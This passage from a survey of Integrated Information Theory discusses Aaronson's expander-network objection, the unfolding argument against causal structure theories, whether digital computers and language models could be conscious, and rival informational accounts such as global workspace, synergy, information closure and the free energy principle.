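Barrett and colleagues still consider the accounts of space and time a notable achievement, since no other major theory of consciousness has comparable ones. Haun and Tononi left out the value of Φ because they were interested in the quality of experience rather than its quantity. The accounts don't require that value, so problems with Φ as a quantity do not automatically undermine them.

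### Aaronson's objection

In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, argued that IIT makes simple devices far more conscious than people:

1. Simple, regular networks that do trivial work can have an arbitrarily large Φ.
2. If Φ measures consciousness, some of these networks are much more conscious than any person.
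3. None of them is.
4. So Φ does not measure consciousness.

He used an early definition of Φ, similar to Tononi's from 2004, which measures the information passing both ways across a system's weakest division. His network has n units, each holding a number from 0 to p − 1, where p is a large prime. At each step, unit i multiplies the first unit's number by 1, the second by i, the third by i² and so on, adds the results, and keeps the remainder after dividing by p. With three units holding 2, 5 and 1, and p = 7, the sums are 8, 16 and 26, so the new numbers are 1, 2 and 5.

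However this network is divided, each side receives the maximum possible information from the other. Every division therefore ties for the weakest, and since the early definition had no rule for ties, Φ has no definite value. Aaronson fixed this by making the second half of the units duplicate the first half. The weakest division is then unique, and Φ is (n/2) log₂ p, half of all the information the network can hold. He argues that with 10¹⁴ units, Φ would exceed any plausible value for a human brain. But the network only evaluates a polynomial, as the error-correcting codes on CDs and DVDs do.

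The construction can be adapted to meet two obvious objections. Real circuits can't connect every unit to every other, but Aaronson replies that sparse networks called expander graphs, in which each gate connects to as few as three others, mix information nearly as well. IIT also requires feedback, which the network gets if its output becomes its next input. The argument requires a physically built network. A DVD player is not a counterexample, because Tononi and Koch hold in *Consciousness* that digital computers would experience next to nothing whatever program they run.

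Noise is a more serious obstacle under IIT 4.0. The 2023 formula for φ_s multiplies the loss across a cut by the probability that every unit reaches its expected next state. Suppose that each severed connection adds 1 ibit to the loss before this multiplication, and that each gate makes an error once in a thousand steps. A square grid of 10,000 gates reaches its expected state with probability 0.00005, so severing the 100 connections across its middle loses only 0.005 ibits. A patch of 484 gates has only 22 such connections, but it reaches its expected state with probability 0.62, so severing them loses about 14 ibits. The patch would have a much higher φ_s than the whole grid, so the grid would not be one subject.

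This gives IIT only limited protection. Engineers could make the gates more reliable, and if neurons make more errors than gates, the same arithmetic limits a brain's complex to even fewer cells. Albantakis and colleagues think neurons are nearly deterministic when their background conditions are well controlled, but if so, the limit on a grid of similarly reliable gates would be just as loose. The 2026 revision by Mayner and colleagues would give Aaronson's error-free network no intrinsic information, because its next state is certain, though a little noise would restore some.

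### Tononi's reply

Tononi did not dispute the first two premises. In a 14-page reply, which Aaronson quotes and answers in *Giulio Tononi and Me*, Tononi accepts that a large network of simple logic gates would be conscious, even if arranged in a square grid. He rejects the third premise because it rests on common sense, which science has often overturned, as it did the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth.

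Aaronson answers that we have to decide what we are measuring before facts can show that we are wrong about it. If a new thermometer shows that ice is hotter than boiling water, we throw the thermometer away, because "hot" means whatever boiling water has more of than ice. Similarly, we start with the clear cases that people are conscious and walls are not, and a theory that gets these wrong is about something other than consciousness. In *The Search for Physical Correlates of Consciousness*, Aaronson (2019) adds that nobody has an independent consciousness meter to check a theory's predictions against.

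Adam McKenty, a reader of Aaronson's blog, objected that we can feel the heat of many objects, but each of us can observe consciousness in only one. Someone who had felt heat only in an electric kettle might reasonably decide that a frying pan can never be hot, since it has no plug. The objection weakens the comparison with thermometers, because our confidence that grids of gates and power grids are not conscious rests on their being unlike us.

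Aaronson also finds it inconsistent that Tononi counts the cerebellum's lack of consciousness in IIT's favour but won't count the grid's against it. However, patients' reports are evidence about whether the cerebellum belongs to the subject who speaks, whereas no report is evidence about whether a grid is conscious. We therefore can't use reports to decide between IIT and a theory that adds a further physical condition and denies that grids are conscious. The objection does not refute IIT, but it shows how far the claim that integration is sufficient for consciousness goes beyond the evidence.

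Tononi's positive argument is that experiencing a blank screen differs from experiencing nothing, because countless locations are present at once, each above, below or beside others, and something physical must specify all these relations. Aaronson replies that although seeing a wall feels like something, it doesn't follow that being a wall does. This misses Tononi's point, which concerns the grid of neurons in the viewer's brain, not the screen. If that grid accounts for the experience of empty space, a similar grid of logic gates might have the same experience.

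But a person's grid of neurons is embedded in a brain, and nobody knows what, if anything, it would experience alone. Someone who thinks the grid needs the rest of the brain to produce experience can accept Haun and Tononi's entire account of space without accepting that the isolated grid is conscious.

Aaronson also asks why the experience of a rope isn't evidence for conscious lines of gates if the experience of a wall is evidence for conscious grids. By the definition of Φ he used, a line's Φ stays small however long the line is, because it can always be cut at a single link, while a square grid's Φ grows with the square root of the number of gates. Supporters of IIT can answer that a line of neurons contributes its structure as part of a larger complex and need not be conscious by itself. But someone who denies that an isolated grid is conscious can say the same about grids.

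The philosopher Adam Pautz (2018) thinks Aaronson's example is not decisive, because supporters can regard the consequence that critics find absurd as a discovery.

### An intense experience of nothing

Barrett and colleagues defend IIT differently. They agree that Φ can grow without limit as an inactive grid gets larger, but deny that this would make the grid highly conscious. If all its gates stay off, its experience never changes, and it is an experience of empty space, with no objects and no sense of time. They suggest describing a conscious state by several quantities, such as the average Φ over a period, how much the structure varies over time, and how complex the structure is. The grid would score high only on average Φ.

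This fits the idea, which they take from Bayne and others, that states of consciousness differ in several ways. There may be no single scale for ranking a vivid dream against a moment of drowsy wakefulness. But it is an incomplete reply to Aaronson, because his network need not be inactive. If the network feeds its output back in, its numbers generally change at every step. It also isn't a uniform grid, since its connections have many different strengths. It could therefore score high on variation and perhaps on complexity, for which Barrett and colleagues give no formula.

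Barrett and colleagues also suggest that the average Φ could measure the intensity of consciousness. A large enough grid would then have a more intense experience than any person, though only of empty space. This is less odd than a grid with a rich mental life, but it is still odd, and they admit that some may find it a problem.

The reply also contradicts one of IIT's main claims. Albantakis and colleagues state that Φ corresponds to the quantity of consciousness, and predict that it is high in waking and dreaming and low in dreamless sleep and under anaesthesia. If a system can have an enormous Φ and only minimal consciousness, a high Φ by itself does not show that a patient or an animal is very conscious. Barrett and colleagues accept that nobody has properly defined which aspect of experience Φ captures, and conclude that the grids challenge the usefulness of Φ but not IIT as a whole.

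A supporter could keep the claim by defining quantity as the amount of structure in an experience. A huge grid would then have more consciousness than a person in the way that a large blank canvas has more places on it than a small portrait. But this no longer tells us what a doctor or a parent wants to know when they ask how conscious someone is. In *What is Integrated Information Theory a Theory Of?*, Pautz (2015) had already asked what it means for a grid with ten times your Φ to have ten times your "amount" of consciousness. Responding to the journalist John Horgan in *Consciousness and "Crazyism"*, he considered several meanings, including the number of experiences, their intensity, the information in them and how much of that information the subject can use. A grid could have a lot of one and almost none of another.

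Barrett and colleagues doubt that any set of measures taken from the Φ-structure could cover awareness of one's own thoughts, the sense of self and the capacity to suffer. If they are right, we could not tell whether the woman is in distress even from a complete Φ-structure of her brain.

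## Causal structure and behaviour: the unfolding argument

Scientists test theories of consciousness by comparing people's brain activity with what they report. If IIT is true, two systems could give exactly the same reports although only one of them is conscious. According to the unfolding argument, a well-known objection, this makes IIT either false or untestable.

### Feedforward and recurrent networks

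In a feedforward network, signals travel only from the input towards the output, so a unit's output never returns to affect it. A recurrent network contains at least one loop.

Like a one-way chain, a purely feedforward network has a φ_s of 0, because in any group of its units at least one receives nothing from the others. No unit affects itself either, so no single unit is a complex. Albantakis and colleagues conclude that such a network cannot be conscious, however it behaves.

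A feedforward network can still do what a loop does, at least for a limited time. Suppose units A and B both detect a tone. Each turns on if there is a tone or if the other unit was on a moment before, and both are off at first. After a single tone, the two units keep each other on, so the loop's state records that a tone has sounded. While there is no tone, each unit copies the other's previous state, which gives the loop a φ_s of 2 ibits by the 2023 formula.

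To unfold this loop over three time steps, we make three copies of the pair and connect each copy only to the next one. Unit A in the second copy listens to B in the first, A in the third listens to B in the second, and likewise for the B units. All six units hear the tone, and we read the answer from A in the third copy. If a tone sounds at the first step only, the two networks behave as follows:

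| Step | Tone | A in the loop | A in the third copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | on | on |
| 2 | off | on | on |
| 3 | off | on | on |
| 4 | off | on | off |

The networks produce the same outputs over the first three steps for all eight possible sequences of tones. At the fourth step the unfolded network no longer retains the tone, and it would need another pair of units to match the other network. *Time consciousness* points out that unfolding adds layers in space and need not change the timing of inputs or outputs. The unfolded network has six units instead of two, and its φ_s is 0.

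### The argument

In *The Unfolding Argument* (2019), Doerig, Schurger and colleagues direct this result against what they call causal structure theories, which hold that consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another. IIT is one. Another is recurrent processing theory, proposed by the neuroscientist Victor Lamme, in which seeing becomes conscious when later visual areas send signals back to earlier ones. The argument has four premises:

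1. Science tests theories of consciousness with physical measurements that rest on people's reports.
2. For any recurrent system, there is a feedforward system that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, and vice versa.
3. Without looking inside them, no experiment can distinguish two systems that give the same outputs for the same inputs.
4. We cannot assume in advance that some kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because the link between the two is what we are trying to discover.

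Suppose someone builds a feedforward system that behaves exactly like a conscious person. If supporters of a causal structure theory accept that the system is conscious, their theory is false. If they deny it, no experiment could show that they are right, so Doerig and colleagues conclude that the theory is outside science.

The second premise relies on theorems showing that both kinds of network can approximate any input-output function as closely as one likes with a finite number of units. This includes experiments that stimulate the brain directly, since the stimulation is another input. Supporters of IIT accept the premise, and Albantakis and colleagues state it themselves.

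Doerig and colleagues illustrate the argument with an implant. Surgeons replace the part of a person's brain that processes sound with a feedforward device that turns the same incoming pulses into the same outgoing ones. The rest of the brain works as before, and the person still says that the rain sounds like music. A supporter of IIT might have to say that the person no longer hears anything, although every hearing test gives the same result as before.

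One can also raise a feedforward network's Φ as high as one likes without changing its behaviour. To do so, one inserts a device like Aaronson's, which has an enormous Φ, and adds units that undo its effect on the signal. If the inserted part instead had the structure that IIT identifies with the smell of ham, then according to IIT the network would smell ham while reporting that it saw a cat.

### May scientists look inside?

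Tsuchiya, Andrillon and Haun (2020), in *A reply to "the unfolding argument"*, object to relying only on behaviour. According to a blog post by SelfAwarePatterns, *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020), they accuse Doerig and colleagues of methodological behaviourism, that is, of basing theories entirely on what subjects outwardly do. They start instead from the link between experience and report that each of us knows at first hand. They also think it fair to use what we know about the inside of a human when comparing one with an unknown machine.

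This amounts to denying that the fourth premise matters. The premise is correct about the beginning of research, since nobody could know before looking that a certain pattern of activity goes with experience. But scientists can learn which indicators to trust. *Falsification and consciousness* (Kleiner and Hoel, 2020) describes experiments that first establish that a reflex eye movement accompanies what people report seeing, and then use the eye movement without asking for reports. Scientists could come to trust a pattern of brain activity in the same way.

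Evidence from people could also count against IIT, regardless of what a feedforward machine might do. For example, Haun and Tononi predict that changing the strength of connections in a person's visual cortex would warp their experience of space. If scientists made such changes and nobody's experience ever warped, that would seriously weaken the theory. So the claim that IIT is wholly outside science is too strong.

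The reply gives much less support to the claim that a feedforward copy of a person would feel nothing. In human brains, recurrence and function change together. Doerig and colleagues suggest that Φ is high in waking brains because loops process a lot of information efficiently inside a small skull. If so, the same data would fit both IIT and a theory based on function. The claim about the copy would then depend on IIT explaining the human data better than the functional theory does, much as claims about the inside of a black hole depend on the success of general relativity elsewhere, though general relativity has passed far more tests.

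In the later paper *When philosophical nuance matters* (2023), Usher, Negro and colleagues, including Tsuchiya, propose keeping the science's methods but restricting, at least for now, the systems on which it is built. This exposes the four premises' unstated assumption that a report is equally good evidence whatever produces it. A recording of "I hear the rain" can be as clear as a person saying it. We believe the person partly because we hear the rain ourselves and the person is built like us, and neither reason applies to the recording. Someone can doubt an unfolded brain's reports on these grounds without simply assuming that IIT is true.

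In *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* (2022), Herzog, Schurger and Doerig answer that IIT separates consciousness from everything measurable. Consciousness would then have no effects, and we could not trust anyone's report of their own experience. But IIT's axioms rely on such reports, so accepting the theory would mean rejecting its foundations.

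Even if something else could produce this report, it is doubtful that this shows experience does not produce it. A test button can set off a fire alarm, but this doesn't show that smoke never does. Supporters of IIT can say that the structure identical to the woman's experience produces her words in her brain, while something else produces them in the copy. They still have to explain why her words should match her experience. If a system could smell ham and report a cat, they need some reason to think that human brains don't make similar mismatches.

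### Which theories can experiments falsify?

Kleiner and Hoel argue that the problem affects nearly every theory of consciousness, without rejecting any of the four premises. In their account of testing, an experiment produces a set of data, o, which can include both recordings from inside the system and the system's reports. A theory predicts from these data which experiences the system might be having, pred(o). The experimenter separately infers an experience, inf(o), usually from the reports. A mismatch, in which the inferred experience is not among the predicted ones, falsifies the theory.

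Suppose a theory predicts a person's experience only from brain recordings, and an experimenter infers it only from the person's reports, so that prediction and inference are independent. If the theory predicts that someone sees a cat, and they report a cat, the theory passes. Now suppose another system gives the same reports but works differently inside, so that the theory predicts some other experience. The experimenter still infers a cat, and the theory fails. Since a universal computer could in principle imitate a brain's responses, such substitutes exist for any theory that makes even minimally informative predictions from a system's internal workings. Kleiner and Hoel conclude that if independence holds, all these theories are already false.

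A theory can avoid the unfolding argument if subjects' reports determine its predictions. But then its predictions can never disagree with what experimenters infer from those reports, so no experiment can falsify it.

This casts doubt on a claim by Doerig and colleagues that theories based on function are safe from the unfolding argument. Using global workspace theory as their example, they show that a feedforward network can also make information available to many processes, as that theory requires, by copying it from layer to layer so that they can read it at any point. But one could also replace a brain with a list that pairs every possible sequence of inputs with the right response. For the loop with the tone, a list of eight rows would cover three steps. Philosophers call a machine that works this way a Blockhead, after Ned Block, who described one in 1981. A list for a person would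 be absurdly long, but it would give the same reports without making information available to many processes.

A supporter of the workspace theory then faces the same choice that Doerig and colleagues pose for IIT. If the list is conscious, the theory is false, and if it isn't, no report could show this. Anyone who uses the unfolding argument against IIT should therefore be willing to use it against most of IIT's rivals. *When philosophical nuance matters* traces part of the dispute to the word "function". Doerig and colleagues use it at a coarse level, while IIT and recurrent processing theory tie consciousness to the abstract organisation of a network, which a supporter could also call functional.

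A useful theory therefore needs predictions that are connected to reports but could still disagree with them. Within a single human brain, predictions and reports are connected because the activity that a theory uses to predict an experience also helps to cause the report. An experimenter cannot change that activity at will and expect the reports to stay the same. This is another reason to study brains before drawing conclusions about arbitrary substitutes.

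Kleiner and Hoel also think critics cannot refute a theory just by pointing to a prediction that seems absurd, such as Aaronson's conscious grid, because a prediction cannot test the theory without something to compare it with.

### The size of the copy

A third reply is that an unfolded brain is impossible in practice. Doerig and colleagues agree that feedforward networks usually need many more units than recurrent ones, although image recognition is an exception. The unfolding described above takes one copy of the whole network for each time step. An hour of behaviour in 10-millisecond steps would take 360,000 copies, or more than 10¹⁵ units for a brain with tens of billions of neurons.

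This does not refute the second premise, which requires only that such a system could exist. IIT's implication that the system would have no experience also holds whether or not anyone builds it. Doerig and colleagues can also point to smaller cases, since both feedforward and recurrent networks have learned to play Atari video games better than people do.

The size of the unfolded copy does weaken the implant example, which was meant to avoid unfolding a whole brain. In a real brain, the areas that process sound also receive signals back from the areas they send to. A feedforward implant would therefore sit inside a larger loop, and its units could still belong to a complex. Doerig and colleagues acknowledge that the example assumes some isolation, and say that one can unfold the whole brain if this fails. But that requires the largest copy, and nobody will ever run that experiment.

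### Three coin counters

Albantakis and colleagues do not regard the gap between behaviour and experience as a problem, and they give their own example of it. A tollbooth opens its gate after eight coins. Three on-off units have eight possible states, just enough to keep count, and Albantakis and colleagues describe three ways to connect them. All three counters open the gate at the same moment and step through eight internal states in the same cycle. They differ only in which pattern of units stands for which number.

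The first counter is one complex with a φ_s of 2 ibits and a Φ of 21.01. The second has the same φ_s but fewer distinctions and relations, and its Φ is only 3.64. In the third, unit A influences B and C but they do not influence A, as in ordinary binary counting, where the first digit flips with every coin regardless of the other two. This third counter has a φ_s of 0 and splits into three complexes with little structure.

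The example goes further than unfolding, because even a full record of the order in which the counters pass through their states would not reveal which had the most integrated information. One would have to intervene on single units to see how they affect one another. Albantakis and colleagues conclude that consciousness is about "being, not doing". However, the integrated information values depend on the 2023 formulas, and under the 2026 revision none of these error-free counters would have any intrinsic information.

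### Digital computers

If behaviour does not guarantee experience, a computer that behaves like a person need not be conscious. *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) applies IIT to small systems of on-off units. One is a basic stored-program computer that simulates another system and matches its function completely. According to IIT, the two do not have the same experience, whichever function the computer simulates. Findlay and colleagues conclude that a computer might simulate every neuron in a person's brain without having that person's experience.

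IIT applies to the hardware, not to what the hardware simulates. A conventional computer keeps its program and data in memory and works on a few pieces at a time, so most of its parts affect one another only through narrow channels. Its transistors don't form dense loops, even if the neurons it simulates do. IIT therefore contradicts computational functionalism, the view that performing the right computations is necessary and sufficient for consciousness.

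Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, reaches a similar conclusion about language models without relying on IIT. Hoel argues that these models are so close to simpler systems with the same inputs and outputs that the requirements for a testable theory rule out their being conscious. But these requirements apply to theories, so a system could be conscious even if no testable theory implied that it was.

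The question reached a wider audience in 2026, when Anil Seth, Ned Block and Tononi published an article in Nature. They write that silicon-based AI "is unlikely to be or become conscious", however intelligent it is (quoted in Fleming, 2026, *Unconscious by default?*), and recommend that researchers treat this as the default position. Steve Fleming, who studies self-awareness, describes three arguments in the article: intelligence and consciousness are different things, computational functionalism is doubtful, and several theories imply that consciousness depends on what a system is made of.

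Fleming criticises the first of these, arguing that the article defines intelligence so broadly, as "doing, or performing functions", that anything a scientist could measure in an AI system counts as intelligence. No ability could then be evidence of consciousness, however closely it resembled consciousness in people. Yet research on human consciousness has advanced by studying abilities such as monitoring one's own thoughts. Fleming also asks why consciousness should depend on biological details if planning and imagination do not.

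The first complaint resembles the unfolding argument, and supporters of IIT can give a similar answer. They do not rule out conscious machines by definition, since they would examine a machine's causal structure and could find a large complex in it. But nothing the machine did could confirm or refute that result, so it would be only as reliable as the theory had proved to be with brains.

The question about biology is a stronger objection to the third line of argument than to IIT, because IIT does not require living cells. In *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, Marshall, Findlay and colleagues hold that any material with the right causes and effects would be enough for consciousness. They conclude that a computer's behaviour does not make it conscious, but leave open whether some computers could be conscious because of what they are. Tononi accepts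 that a grid of logic gates could be conscious, so on his theory the obstacle is the layout of present computers, not silicon itself.

Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, show how much depends on this choice of level. They distinguish five levels of description, including a system's behaviour, its computations and its causal structure, and combine the evidence at each level with a degree of confidence that it is the level that matters. For current language models, the resulting probability of consciousness ranges from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8. They present these figures to show how sensitive the result is to the assumptions, not as an estimate.

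Fleming suspects that the idea of a consciousness separate from behaviour and function will be abandoned, as élan vital was, the special force that people once thought living things must contain. Biologists stopped needing that force once they had explained growth, reproduction and inheritance, because nothing about life seemed left to explain. The two sides disagree about whether a complete account of what brains do would leave anything about experience unexplained, so the comparison describes Fleming's position well but gives supporters of IIT little reason to change theirs.

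## Other informational notions: broadcast, synergy, closure and boundaries

IIT is the most detailed attempt to explain consciousness in terms of information. Rival theories use other notions of information, and they also need a criterion for where one subject ends.

### Broadcast

According to Baars's global workspace theory, the brain contains many specialised processors, such as those that recognise faces, which work unconsciously and in parallel. Information becomes conscious when it enters a workspace that makes it available to all of them, so that the person can remember it, talk about it or act on it. From 1998 the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed this into the global neuronal workspace theory, in which neurons with long fibres form the workspace by linking distant parts of the cortex, especially the prefrontal and parietal areas.

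A simulation in *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness* shows how information might enter consciousness. The model has four areas, A to D, with A and B closest to the senses. A very brief stimulus produces only a short pulse in A and B. If the stimulus lasts longer than a threshold, firing spreads to C and D, which send signals back, and the activity then sustains itself. Dehaene and Changeux call this sudden change ignition. Only the neurons that represent one object ignite, and they suppress neurons that represent competing objects.

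Ignition gives the theory a natural line between conscious and unconscious contents, because activity either dies out or sustains itself. The workspace's limited capacity is also meant to explain unity. Dehaene (2026) said in a lecture at the Collège de France that only one coalition of processors at a time sends its output there. This explains why a workspace holds one thing at a time, but it doesn't explain why a brain has one workspace or which neurons belong to the subject. The coalition changes from moment to moment, and the theory has no rule for how many processors must receive information before it counts as global.

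Dehaene equates consciousness with global availability, which he calls "precisely what we subjectively experience as a conscious state" in a passage that *Are we ever aware of concepts?* quotes. The main objection, which the philosopher Ned Block and Victor Lamme have pressed, is that people may experience more than they can access. Sperling's viewers, for example, seemed to see the whole grid of letters but could report less than half of it. Supporters of the workspace theory have to say that the unreported letters were not conscious, or only vaguely so. This is hard to settle because the evidence consists of reports, which require access.

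### Synergy

Synergy is information that several sources carry together but none carries alone. Suppose we toss two fair coins, and a lamp lights if exactly one lands heads, a rule called exclusive-or. Seeing only one coin leaves the odds on the lamp even, so each coin alone carries 0 bits about it. The two together carry 1 bit, all of it synergy. *What it is like to be a bit* (Luppi, Mediano and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a person's two eyes. Information available from either eye is redundant, information about the far edge of the visual field is unique to one eye, and information about depth is synergistic because it takes both.

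Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2021), in *Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition*, use these distinctions to examine an older measure of integrated information. It takes what a whole system's present state reveals about its next state, and subtracts what each part's present state reveals about that part's own next state. They apply it to three systems of two on-off units, X and Y:

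- Y copies X's previous state, and X changes at random.
- X turns on if exactly one of the two units was on before, and Y changes at random.
- Each unit alone looks random, but the number of units that are on always stays odd or always stays even.

In each system the whole carries 1 bit and the parts carry none, so the measure is 1 for all three. But in the copying system, the bit moves from one unit to the other. In the exclusive-or system, it starts out in the pair and ends up in one unit. In the odd-or-even system, only the pair ever holds it.

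The older measure can also be negative. If two units always match and each keeps its state, the whole carries 1 bit and so does each part, so the measure subtracts the shared bit twice and gives 1 − 2 = −1. Mediano and colleagues' framework allows a revised measure that adds the shared bit back, and the pair then scores 0.

Luppi, Mediano and colleagues (2024), in *A synergistic workspace for human consciousness revealed by Integrated Information Decomposition*, combined this with workspace theory. They used brain scans of 100 resting people to estimate synergy and redundancy between pairs of 454 regions, and identified the workspace as the regions whose interactions were mostly synergistic. Some of these regions had synergistic links with many parts of the brain, which suggested that they gather information. Others had redundant links with many parts, as expected of broadcasters, since broadcasting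 sends out copies. In 15 volunteers under the anaesthetic propofol and 22 patients with severe brain injuries, the revised measure decreased between gathering regions, and it recovered when the volunteers woke. During anaesthesia and in the patients, it also increased in the lateral prefrontal cortex, which workspace theorists consider a main broadcaster, though that result depended more on the method of analysis.

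Luppi and colleagues claim only that synergy and consciousness are correlated, not that synergy is consciousness or causes it. They also offer no rule for finding a subject's boundary. The researchers choose the brain regions and calculate synergy between pairs of them, not across the whole brain.

The numbers also depend on which definition of redundancy the researcher chooses. Mediano and colleagues distinguish sixteen ways a pair can carry information from one moment to the next, but standard theory supplies only fifteen equations for them. The missing equation comes from the definition of redundancy, and their framework allows different definitions.

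Another difficulty is that synergy is easy to produce. In the copying and exclusive-or systems, influence between the units runs in only one direction, so both would have a φ_s of 0 under IIT 4.0. Griffith (2026), in *Quantifying Spacetime Integration across a Partition with Synergy*, sees no major conflict between synergy and IIT's axioms, and proposes four ways to measure the damage from a cut as lost synergy. Used this way, synergy would refine IIT's notion of integration, and IIT's search for the best set of units could still determine the boundary.

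### Closure

We are not aware of the noisy firing of our own neurons. Chang, Biehl and colleagues (2020), in *Information Closure Theory of Consciousness*, take this as a clue to the scale at which consciousness occurs. A description of a system is informationally closed if its present state predicts its next state as well as anything else could, so that knowing the finer details or the surroundings would add nothing. They require the description to carry information about the surroundings as well, because otherwise an isolated clock would qualify. The amount is

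NTIC = I(next; environment) − I(next; environment | now)

where I is mutual information, "next" and "now" are the description's states, and the bar means that "now" is already known. NTIC stands for non-trivial informational closure.

The odd-or-even system is an example. Nobody can predict whether either unit will be on, but whether the number of active units is odd or even can be predicted perfectly from whether it is odd or even now. Knowing which unit is on doesn't help. Suppose a nearby lamp was equally likely to start on or off, never changes, and was on if and only if the number was odd. The lamp then provides 1 bit of information about whether the next number will be odd or even, but none if the present answer is already known. NTIC is therefore 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

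Chang and colleagues claim that a process is conscious if and only if it is closed in this way with a positive NTIC, that its state is the content of the experience, and that NTIC is the level of consciousness. On this account, two noisy units beside a lamp would have a very simple experience. A feedforward network that exactly copies a predictable signal could also have one, which IIT rules out. The theory suggests that consciousness in brains occurs at intermediate scales, because single neurons are too noisy to be closed and the universe as a whole has no environment to carry information about.

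The boundary is the theory's weak point, as Chang and colleagues admit. Suppose there are two such pairs of units, each with its own lamp. Each pair is closed and has an NTIC of 1 bit, and the two pairs together are also closed, with an NTIC of 2 bits. The theory does not determine whether there are two small subjects, one larger subject, or all three. Chang and colleagues suggest synergy as a remedy. Requiring it would leave two subjects here, because the pairs are independent and describing them together reveals nothing beyond what each reveals separately.

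There is also very little evidence. Chang and colleagues knew of only two studies of the relevant properties in nerve cells, both in the salamander retina. The activity of groups of cells there predicted both the stimulus and the groups' own future activity. This fits the theory, but few people would expect to find a conscious subject in a retina.

### Information passed on through time

Revach and Salti (2022), in *Consciousness as the Temporal Propagation of Information*, start from the continuity of experience. They treat a system as both sender and receiver, and consciousness as the information it sends to its own future. On their account, a system is more conscious the more its next state depends on its own past rather than on its surroundings. When someone daydreams, for example, thoughts lead to further thoughts, whereas a reflex depends almost entirely on the stimulus.

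For example, a unit that is on half the time and keeps its state nine times in ten passes about 0.53 bits to its own next state at each step. A photodiode that responds only to its screen passes no information to its own next state.

On this account, consciousness has degrees and forms nested levels, with slower and more stable patterns at the top. Revach and Salti associate the conscious self with the highest level, but they do not deny experience to the levels below, so one brain could contain many subjects. They explain the sense of a bodily boundary by the properties that stay constant as we move around, which we take to be our own. This may explain how a creature comes to represent its body as a self, but it doesn't explain which cells share an experience.

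Revach and Salti present this as a view of what consciousness is, not merely of what accompanies it. An obvious objection is that a million switches that each keep their state pass on a million bits, so they would seem to count as conscious. Revach and Salti assume a system that continuously perceives its surroundings, which might exclude the switches. But if perceiving only means responding to the surroundings, a thermostat does it too, and if it means conscious perception, the account assumes what it is meant to explain.

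### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle is a theory of how systems persist. A system that lasts must avoid states that would destroy it, and according to Friston it can therefore be described as minimising free energy, an upper limit on how surprising its sensory inputs are under its own model of the world. Surprise is −log₂ p, where p is the input's probability under the model. An input with probability 0.9 has a surprise of 0.15 bits, and one with probability 0.1 has 3.3 bits. Active inference, the theory of behaviour that grew out of this principle, holds that creatures reduce surprise by improving the model and by acting to get the inputs they expect.

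We can only speak of a system's inputs if we separate the system from its surroundings. Friston does this with a Markov blanket, a set of states that screens off the inside from the outside. Once we know the state of the blanket, the state of the inside gives no further information about the outside. Suppose a sensor on a window reports the weather correctly nine times in ten, and a unit inside the house copies the sensor correctly nine times in ten. The unit's state alone carries about 0.32 bits of information about the weather. Once we know the sensor's reading, the unit's state adds nothing, so the sensor is the blanket.

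A Markov blanket separates a system from its surroundings without a threshold for how weak a link must be, but it does so in many places at once. In a chain of five units, each copying the one before, every unit in the middle is a blanket between the units on either side of it. In the body, a cell's membrane can be a blanket, and so can the surface of an organ or of the whole organism. Friston and others describe living things as blankets within blankets, which suits a theory of how cells cooperate to form an organism. But a liver cell has a blanket just as a person does, so having one cannot be what makes something the conscious subject. Adding a requirement that conscious systems plan ahead would not single out the person either, because companies also plan.

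The principle makes no claim about consciousness, so the question of identity or correlation arises only for theories that build on it. Some critics also complain that it is too general to test. Friston has replied that it is mathematics, which experiments are not supposed to refute, although they can test active inference.

Some researchers have tried to connect the principle with IIT. Kearney (2026), in *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation*, starts from the most random set of histories consistent with what we know about a system, and defines information as how far the system's actual behaviour departs from it. The probabilities central to IIT 3.0 follow from this definition. For certain kinds of random dynamics, active inference is a mirror image of the same mathematics, and in some simple models information equals prediction error. Kearney also cites an experiment on cultured neurons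 in which Φ rose and fell with a measure of surprise (a correlation of 0.879). A shared derivation would explain why the two quantities move together, but it doesn't show that either is consciousness. IIT's formulas have also changed since version 3.0.

*Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework* (Langer, van Oostrum and Ay, 2024) tested the connection with simulated agents that learned to steer around a track without touching the walls. Each agent had two sensors and a model of its world with two, three or four on-off units. The researchers ran 1,000 agents of each size for 50,000 steps. In the largest agents, lower free energy was strongly associated with higher values of a simple measure of integration. The link was weaker for the Φ of IIT 3.0, very weak for that of IIT 4.0, and nearly absent for φ_s. Langer and colleagues conclude that free energy may be related to the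 integration of information without being related to consciousness as IIT defines it. They calculated integration for the agents' models, whereas supporters of IIT would apply their formulas to the computer running the simulation.

Among these approaches, only IIT has a rule that allows at most one subject among overlapping sets of cells:

| Approach | What sets the boundary | Overlapping subjects in one brain? | Relation to consciousness |
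|---|---|---|---|
| IIT | The highest φ_s | No | Identity |
| Global neuronal workspace | The coalition that ignites | No rule, though one workspace suggests one subject | Identity, for Dehaene |
| Synergy | Nothing; researchers choose the regions | Not addressed | Correlation |
| Information closure | A description that predicts itself | Yes | Identity |
| Temporal propagation | Patterns that persist | Yes, nested | Identity |
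| Free energy principle | A Markov blanket | Blankets nest; subjects not addressed | None by itself |

### Strong and weak IIT

IIT has a strong and a weak form. According to the strong form, an experience is identical to an integrated structure of causes and effects, wherever one occurs. According to the weak form, measures inspired by the theory track consciousness and help to explain it in particular circumstances, such as human sleep or anaesthesia. Barrett and colleagues regard the weak form as a return to the dynamic core hypothesis.

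They defend the distinction by arguing that the brain evidence so far fits both forms equally well. Researchers have measured only proxies for Φ in brains. Barrett and colleagues object to calling these approximations, because an approximation has a known limit on its error. Newton's theory approximates Einstein's for a rocket's path, because physicists can calculate how far apart the two can be. A country's gross domestic product is a proxy for its standard of living, because no formula links the two. The measures used for Φ are proxies in the same sense, and they reflect at most two of IIT's six axioms. In simple models, the same change often moves different proxies in opposite directions. A successful proxy is therefore evidence that something like integration matters, but it gives little support to one formula over another.

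A theorist who accepts the weak form, that integration is only a sign of consciousness in human brains, avoids the most serious objections. On this view, Aaronson's grid need not be conscious, and an unfolded copy of a person raises no special problem.

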